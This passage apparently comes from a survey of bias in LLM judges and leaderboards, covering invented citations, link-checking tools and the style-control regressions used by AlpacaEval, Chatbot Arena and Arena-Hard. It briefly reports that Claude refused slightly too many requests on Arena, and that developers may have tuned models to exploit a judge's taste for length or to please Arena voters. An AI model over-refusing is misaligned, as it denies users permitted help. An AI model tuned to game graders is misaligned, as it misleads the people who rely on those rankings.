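Yin and colleagues found that newer judges can still choose a wrong answer with an invented citation, even when they can identify the citation as fake. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own verdicts for bias, it corrected 28 of its 106 errors; the warning about appeals to authority had corrected more than twice as many. When the model left an error uncorrected, it typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The warning may work better because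 it tells the judge before the verdict how much weight to give a citation.

An invented citation may also harm a correct answer. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims, with or without a citation. Adding an invented citation to a true claim raised the models' error rates by 3 to 22 points. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models. The models responded to single claims and did not compare answers, but an evaluator with the same weakness could reject a correct answer because of its citation.

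### Giving the evaluator a way to check

Web access helps an evaluator identify invented references, though not reliably. Naboulsi first looked up citations automatically in scholarly and legal databases, and the results matched a human check on 46% of a 50-citation sample. Adding an LLM that could search the web and open pages raised agreement to 96%. On a second sample with more invented citations, the combined system was right 72% of the time, compared with 55% for calling every citation real. About a fifth of the citations it called invented were genuine. Naboulsi made all the human checks alone, so the true accuracy is uncertain.

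*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave judges a record showing whether newer versions had replaced the documents an answer cited. When the record was correct, the judges were nearly as accurate as the record itself. When the researchers removed entries, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than when they had only the texts, and they usually didn't mention that entries were missing. When the researchers marked the record as unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges performed nearly as they had without it, including in their false alarms.

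Developers can also remove bad links before an evaluator sees the answer. Rao and colleagues built a tool that tests whether a link works and, if it doesn't, whether the Wayback Machine has ever stored a copy. When three commercial models used it to revise their own answers, the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

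Such a tool would have missed any swapped links in Hou and colleagues' experiment that still worked. To catch those, an evaluator would have to open each page and compare its title with the reference. Checking whether the source supports the claim would also require reading it.

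## Correcting leaderboards for style

A leaderboard ranks chat models by how often their answers win comparisons. If the people or the LLM judge deciding those comparisons favor long, formatted answers, models that write that way rank higher. AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard each estimate this advantage from ordinary comparisons, without rewriting any answers, and then subtract it. They use a regression much like the one in Hou and colleagues' analysis of citations.

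Correcting for style with a regression lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th on Chatbot Arena and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. But the answers being compared also differ in content, so the correction may remove some real differences in quality.

### AlpacaEval: an LLM judge, corrected for length

AlpacaEval has a GPT-4 Turbo judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its answers. This score was easy to inflate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked for concise answers, it fell to 22.9%.

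Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, they fit

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The $\theta$ terms are the strengths of the two models. The middle term accounts for length, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two models' answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi_m$ is how much length affects model $m$'s results. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. The corrected score is the average probability over all instructions when the length term is set to zero.

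Suppose the strength and difficulty terms add up to −0.4 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since $\tanh(1)$ is about 0.76, a length weight of 0.8 adds 0.61. The total is 0.21, which gives the model a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, its chance would be $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%. Most of the benefit comes from the first extra standard deviation because tanh levels off. For an answer three standard deviations longer, the length term would add only 0.80.

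After the correction, the baseline's score ranged from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one, a much narrower range than before. An older GPT-4 model, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. Claude 3 Opus went from 29.0% to 40.4% and rose five places. Three open models tuned with PairRM, a small pairwise preference model, each fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues think developers of open models may have exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

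The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Arena's human votes were not corrected for style at the time, so if the judge had given length the same weight as the voters did, removing the effect of length should have lowered the correlation. The increase suggests that the judge gave length more weight than the voters did, but the evidence is modest, with a p-value of 0.07 for the difference between the two correlations.

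### Chatbot Arena: human voters, corrected for length and Markdown

Arena's ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chat model one strength and predicts votes from the difference. In August 2024, the research group that ran the site added four style terms, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big).$$

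The $\beta$ terms are the models' strengths. Each $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in length, headers, bold text or lists, and $\gamma_k$ is how much voters appear to value that difference. The style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths, which amounts to setting every $z_k$ to zero. Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena uses the same length coefficient for every model.

LMSYS measure each difference relative to the total:

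$$z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right),$$

where $f$ is the number of tokens, headers, bold elements or lists. Before normalising, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. This works well for length but crudely for Markdown. One bold phrase against none gives a difference of 1, and so do thirty bold phrases against none.

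The next table gives the coefficients under different sets of controls. The last row comes from LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 extension that added terms for emojis and tone.

| Style terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
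| Length, Markdown, emojis and tone | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

If LMSYS normalise in the usual way, each coefficient is the effect of one standard deviation. Between two equally strong models, one standard deviation of extra length would then raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while one standard deviation more of lists, headers and bold text together would raise it only to 52%. These figures give a rough, low human baseline for formatting. They are close to the 57% preference for Markdown that Soumik found in two readers, and far below GPT-4 Turbo's 89.5% cue win rate for bold text. The comparison is loose because Arena's answers are not matched pairs.

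Small coefficients still moved models several places because many of the scores were close. Five models in the table below shared sixth place before the correction.

| Model | Uncorrected rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both | Hard prompts, before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 → 4 |
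| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 11 → 7 |

LMSYS call the Markdown effects "second order" compared with length, but correcting for Markdown alone raised Claude 3 Opus eight places, while correcting for length alone raised it only two. LMSYS also write that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change.

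### Arena-Hard: an LLM judge with the same style terms

Arena-Hard is an automatic benchmark of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, with each pair presented in both orders. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) added style terms like Arena's to the score calculation, using the density of Markdown elements.

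When style control was applied to both the benchmark and Arena's votes on hard prompts, the rank correlation between them was 98.6%. The uncorrected benchmark's correlation with the same corrected Arena ranking was 94.9%, but comparing these figures favours style control, because the lower one pairs an uncorrected ranking with a corrected one. With neither ranking corrected, the correlation was 96.7%, so the gain from style control was about two points in a comparison of 20 models. This closer agreement doesn't show that the correction is right. If long answers really are better, the correction removes the same real advantage from both rankings.

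An experiment with Llama 3.1 70B is more informative because the researchers changed the style themselves, by giving the model different instructions about how to write. They scored each version with and without style control.

| Instruction to the model | Uncorrected score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use Markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
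| Use no Markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Asking a model for detail raised its uncorrected score by 9 points but lowered its corrected score by about 2. Asking it to avoid Markdown lowered the uncorrected score by 7 points and the corrected score by less than 2. None of these instructions raised the corrected score, and Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't game the corrected scores through length or Markdown.

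The result for Markdown, however, looks like an overcorrection. Asking for Markdown had raised the uncorrected score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered the corrected score by 6.8. The standard answers may already have contained as much Markdown as the judge would reward, while the regression still penalized any more. Alternatively, the instruction may have made the content worse, and the judge's preference for Markdown hid this in the uncorrected score.

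### The three rankings in 2025 and 2026

Chatbot Arena became a company called LMArena in 2025 and has since renamed itself Arena. According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, its style-controlled text ranking was the default view by late October 2026, with Gemini 4 Carbon in first place. LMArena's public *Arena-Rank* code includes an example of the style-controlled calculation.

The April 2025 extension had a language model classify each answer's tone, from very negative to very positive. A very positive tone had a coefficient of +0.029 and a neutral one −0.026, while the number of emojis had almost no effect (−0.004). Controlling for all of these features moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down the leaderboard and Claude 3.7 up. The site's operators said that month, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta had customised this version of Maverick to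 optimise for human preference and should have made that clearer. The regression could show that Maverick's rank depended partly on style, but not that Meta had tuned the model to please voters.

Arena doesn't apply the style correction by default to every leaderboard. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 it returned the default ranking of search systems to an ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons between two models. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression, as it had for style.

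Other leaderboards have also adopted the idea. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes style control for a ranking based on users' preferences.

The second version of Arena-Hard has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. It uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges and still supports style control, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*. The maintainers' public dataset dates from May 2025. Not every published Arena-Hard score is corrected for style, since the testing toolkit EvalScope runs the original version without style control.

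AlpacaEval still uses its 2024 length correction, which does not adjust for Markdown. Dubois and colleagues note that developers could correct for other features, such as lists, in the same way. AlpacaEval's judge and baseline are also far weaker than current models.

### Re-ranking models with a repaired reward model

These three methods correct the verdicts after the voters or the judge have given them. Developers can also correct a trained preference model itself. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models on AlpacaEval's prompts with a standard reward model, then with the two-head model they had trained to ignore bold text and lists.

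| Model | Standard reward model | Repaired reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 2 |
| OpenPipe's GPT-4 Turbo system | 7 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B, further tuned with WPO | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 8 |

All four Llama models fell and all four Claude and GPT-4 entries rose. The new order is more plausible in some respects. For example, the repaired reward model ranks GPT-4 Turbo above the small Llama 3 8B, whereas the standard one ranked it below. But the repaired model still ranks a tuned version of the same 8-billion-parameter model above GPT-4 Turbo. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their reward model, itself built on Llama, favours answers from the Llama family, a preference that removing two style cues does not eliminate.

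They also calculated the ranks from Elo scores, which in their set-up change by up to 32 points after each comparison. The final scores therefore depend partly on the order of the comparisons, and models of similar strength can swap places by chance. Without the scores or their margins of error, readers can't tell which of the one-place moves reflect more than chance.

The Llama models' fall also doesn't fully match the results from human voters. Llama 3.1 405B lost a place here, but on Arena it kept its overall rank and gained a place on hard prompts. The two rankings include different models, so a difference of one or two places may not mean much.

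### Style, merit and what the regression can't separate

Subtracting the apparent effect of style could penalise a model whose longer answers contain more useful information.

The regression avoids one version of this problem because it estimates a model's strength separately from the effect of length. A model that writes long answers and is also good on average can still receive a high strength. The regression estimates the length coefficient mainly from comparisons where the difference in length is larger or smaller than usual for the two models.

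The problem remains if a model's longer answers are also its better ones. Suppose voters value one standard deviation of extra length at 0.10 for its own sake, and the extra information that comes with it at 0.149. The regression doesn't include a measure of information, so it would attribute the full 0.249 to length. A model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its rivals' would then have its score reduced by 0.249, although more than half of that came from better content.

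Dubois and colleagues deliberately constructed an extreme case by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that compared well with the baseline and were about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, as it should be for answers with almost no content. But because bad answers were now always short, the regression attributed the losses to length, and the corrected win rate rose to 25.9%. A penalty on large length weights reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

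Refusals could have a similar effect on Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviewed individual comparisons and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusals tend to be short and to lose. If the regression attributes some of those losses to length, style control will partly remove Claude's penalty for refusing, which may account for some of Claude's rise. LMSYS mention refusal-related words as a possible extra feature, but they don't include them among their four style terms.

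The correction can also miss some effects of style. Model rankings changed when LMArena added emojis and tone, so the first four terms had not captured every effect. Using a single coefficient for each feature also assumes that the feature has the same effect on every prompt. In LMArena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena suggests reflects prompts such as "Roast me". Tone is part of the answer's quality on those prompts because the user asked for a harsh one.

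LMSYS acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that the correlation between length and quality is a possible confounder. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. LMSYS describe style control as a first step that shows rankings with and without the effect of style. They planned randomised trials to measure that effect directly, but the April 2025 extension was still observational. Dubois and colleagues make a narrower claim for their AlpacaEval correction, which assumes that the reader wants to compare models as if their answers had the same length.

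Arena's style coefficients describe human taste, so someone choosing a chatbot that users will like may want the uncorrected ranking. To correct an LLM judge, a developer could fit the same regression to the judge's verdicts and to human votes on the same answers, then subtract only the part of the judge's style preference that exceeds the human one.

Even a judge that matched human votes perfectly might not measure what a developer cares about. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

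The regression works on a live ranking, with real prompts and every model on the list, and it avoids the broken sentences and lost content that rewriting can cause. A large change in rank is a good reason to suspect that style is helping a model, but establishing the cause requires changing the style and leaving the rest alone. A site like Arena could do this for Markdown by showing a random half of its voters the answers with rendered formatting and the other half the same answers as clean plain text. Length would be much harder to test, because shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.
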